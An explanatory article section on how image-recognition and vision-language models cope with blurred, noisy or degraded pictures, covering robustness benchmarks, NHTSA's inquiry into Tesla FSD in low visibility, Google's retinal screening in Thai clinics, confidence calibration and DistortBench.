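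*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports small, uneven changes in accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. As severity increased over three levels, accuracy went from 59.3% to 59.8% to 55.3% under Gaussian blur, and from 59.3% to 60.9% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise. Restoring the damaged image features without also adapting the part of the model that processes them changed these figures by less than one point.

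### Tests of closed models

Companies that sell access to their best models usually don't release the parameters, but researchers can still test the models on damaged images. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports a test of eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures in which only selected parts were blurred. The top models' scores fell by 1 to 3 points when the blurred part could be worked out from the rest of the figure, and by about 8 to 10 points when it couldn't. GPT-5.2's score, for example, fell from 91.6 to 88.9 in one case of the first kind and to 81.7 in one of the second.

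When no viewer could recover a missing value from a blurred picture, a model's failure to give it is little evidence of how well the model sees. The small losses on questions that can be answered from context show that a model can make up for poor input by reasoning. A simple accuracy score on blurred pictures is harder to interpret because it combines both kinds of question.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested closed models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on chemistry and mathematics questions. Rehman and Shafique blurred whole pictures, lowered their contrast, cropped them and rotated them. They conclude that high accuracy on clean pictures doesn't reliably predict robustness. Their main index averages four quantities: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in how well stated confidence matches accuracy, the narrowing of the range of answers, and a score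 for the types of error. The narrowing of answers resembles the drift towards "bottle" that Geirhos and colleagues saw in 2018. Because the index is an average, two models can have the same value even if one loses much more accuracy.

None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, which belong to the leading closed families of late 2026. The older results are a poor guide to how these models would do, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and the models in VLM-RobustBench are far smaller. Even among those smaller models, the loss under the same shot noise ranged from about 5 to 13 points depending on the family, and model size did not predict it.

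## Systems in use: degraded images on the road and in the clinic

A system that receives a poor image can process it as usual, warn someone, or reject it. In 2017, Google's image service processed a noisy picture of a teapot as usual and labelled it "biology", but little depended on the answer. The answer matters much more when the image comes from a car's cameras or shows a patient's retina, and in those settings warnings and rejections also have drawbacks.

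### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver.

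In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
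| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | 9, and 6 more possibly related |

One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, was fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's table lists one death and one injury, while E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports two injuries. The table also counts two "injury incidents", which may explain the difference.

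In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A very late alert is of little use. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in just over three seconds.

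Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The figures don't give a crash rate. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. A rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather.

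### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

NHTSA wants to know which conditions FSD stays engaged in, which make it hand control back to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all. For each handover, Tesla has to report how long the system took to detect the obstruction after it first appeared, and how long it then took to issue the alert. NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

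Several requests concern the balance between missed conditions and false alarms. NHTSA asks for the thresholds and error counts of two versions of the detection software, and for any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause. An invented example shows why a company would want such changes. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold makes the alarms more credible, but the detector then misses more of the impaired minutes.

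In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

NHTSA also asks about 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the view gets worse. In April 2025, Tesla said that a capability called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA wants the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have this capability.

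Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter quotes only the document's suggestive title, so it's too early to treat the document as an admission.

### Tesla's answer and the state of the inquiry

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and NHTSA moved the deadline for those to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash. The requests about the alert's colour and the detector's thresholds kept the August deadline.

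The public may see little of what Tesla sends to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought confidentiality for marked data on eight incidents.

NHTSA was still investigating when it granted the extension and had not announced finding a defect. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. According to E&E News, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency needs to force a recall.

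NHTSA's inquiry is weak evidence about how neural networks handle blur and noise. Strong glare can saturate part of a camera's sensor, and a network can't recognise anything where every pixel is fully white. By contrast, extra training recovered most of the accuracy lost on the blurred photographs of 2016. Thick dust can hide a car from people too, and NHTSA's documents don't record how much the drivers could see. The closest laboratory test is probably artificial fog, which affects networks differently from blur and noise.

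NHTSA also has not established which part failed. The camera may have recorded too little, or the network that detects vehicles may have missed one that was visible in the picture. The "alleged defect" in NHTSA's documents is narrower than either of these and concerns the failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Google designed its screening system for diabetic eye disease to reject photographs it classified as too poor in quality. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. A nurse photographs the back of each eye, and a network checks the photographs for signs of damage. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed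 in Clinics*.

In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 pictures, or 21%. If rejections for a patient's two eyes were unrelated, about 38% of patients would have had at least one picture rejected. The real share was probably lower, because the same nurse takes both pictures in the same room.

The rooms were a large part of the problem. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

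When the system rejected a picture, the patient was referred to an eye specialist, often at another site on another day. Patients could lose a day's work and be left worrying about a disease they might not have. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and were frustrated when the system rejected one in which they saw no sign of disease.

Refusing was still defensible, since a patient wrongly given the all-clear can lose their sight. Whether 21% was too many depends on how often the system would have misread those pictures, which the refusal rate does not measure.

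Google's team then changed the study's rules so that eye specialists would review the refused pictures alongside the patient's medical records and refer only the patients who needed it. This spared patients unnecessary journeys, but it took up the time of specialists, whose scarcity was a reason for automating the screening.

In a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the pictures. Unreadable pictures were still a reason for referral.

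### Why confidence is a poor guide to when to refuse

The simplest rule is to refuse to classify an image when the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. This works only if the network is well calibrated, which means, for example, that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

The usual measure sorts a network's answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

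expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a network is 90% confident on 100 pictures and gets 70 right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on clean images and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration worsened with severity for every method they tried. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's median calibration error across the corrupted test sets was about 13 points, and on the worst quarter of those sets the error was about 29 points or more.

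One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on clean pictures. It worked well on clean pictures, but its advantage shrank as the corruption got stronger, since a constant chosen for sharp pictures may not suit blurred ones.

Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks worked best. It reduced the median error to about 4 points and the 75th-percentile error to about 11. The networks tend to disagree on strange pictures, which lowers the average confidence. Running them all takes several times as much computing as running one.

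These results can be reconciled with those of Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that VGG-16 spread its probabilities over more classes when pictures were blurred. Confidence can fall under blur while accuracy falls faster. A system that uses a confidence threshold set on clean pictures will then reject more blurred pictures than clean ones and still accept too many wrong predictions.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that recent designs, particularly some without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less under distribution shift. So the 2019 numbers shouldn't be applied to a current image classifier without testing it. They also don't cover vision-language models that state their confidence in words.

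### Can a model tell what is wrong with a picture?

A vision-language model might avoid the problem by checking the image and reporting, for example, that it is too blurred to read. This requires the model to recognise blur. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on this skill, 17 of them open and one closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.4).

The test used 13,500 pictures, made by applying 27 distortions at five severities to 100 photographs. The model was given only the distorted picture and had to choose among four descriptions, such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3 (Moderate)". One wrong option named the right distortion at the wrong level, another named a different distortion at the right level, and the third was wrong about both. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always recognised the distortion but guessed its level would score 50%.

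Three people with experience in imaging answered the same kind of question for 256 of the pictures.

| Observer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 65.7% |
| Three people, individual average | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, the best model | 61.9% |
| Same model, writing out its reasoning first | 58.2% |

Goyal and colleagues place the best model just below people who know the field, but the majority vote used for the human score leaves out 23 pictures on which all three people disagreed, presumably some of the hardest. Counting those as wrong would lower the human score to about 60%, making the best model roughly level with people on a task that is hard for both.

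The models averaged 67% accuracy on Gaussian blur and 66% on impulse noise, but below 27% on the traces left by noise removal. Larger models weren't reliably better, and writing out reasoning first lowered the score in four of five pairs of models.

GPT-5.4's score depended most on severity, rising from 38.4% at the mildest level to 72.9% at the strongest. For a system that has to decide when to refuse, this pattern is less of a problem than it looks, because a barely visible distortion usually matters less to the answer. Most open models that answered directly did well at both extremes and worst at levels 2 and 3. This may be partly because a moderate distortion can be mistaken for a milder or a stronger one, while the extremes can be mistaken in only one direction.

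Being able to name a distortion isn't enough to decide when to refuse an image. Every picture in DistortBench is distorted and no answer option says that the picture is fine, so the test can't measure false alarms, which caused much of the trouble in the Thai clinics. The right decision also depends on the question. A blur that hides a small bleed in the retina may not matter if the question is only whether the photograph shows an eye.
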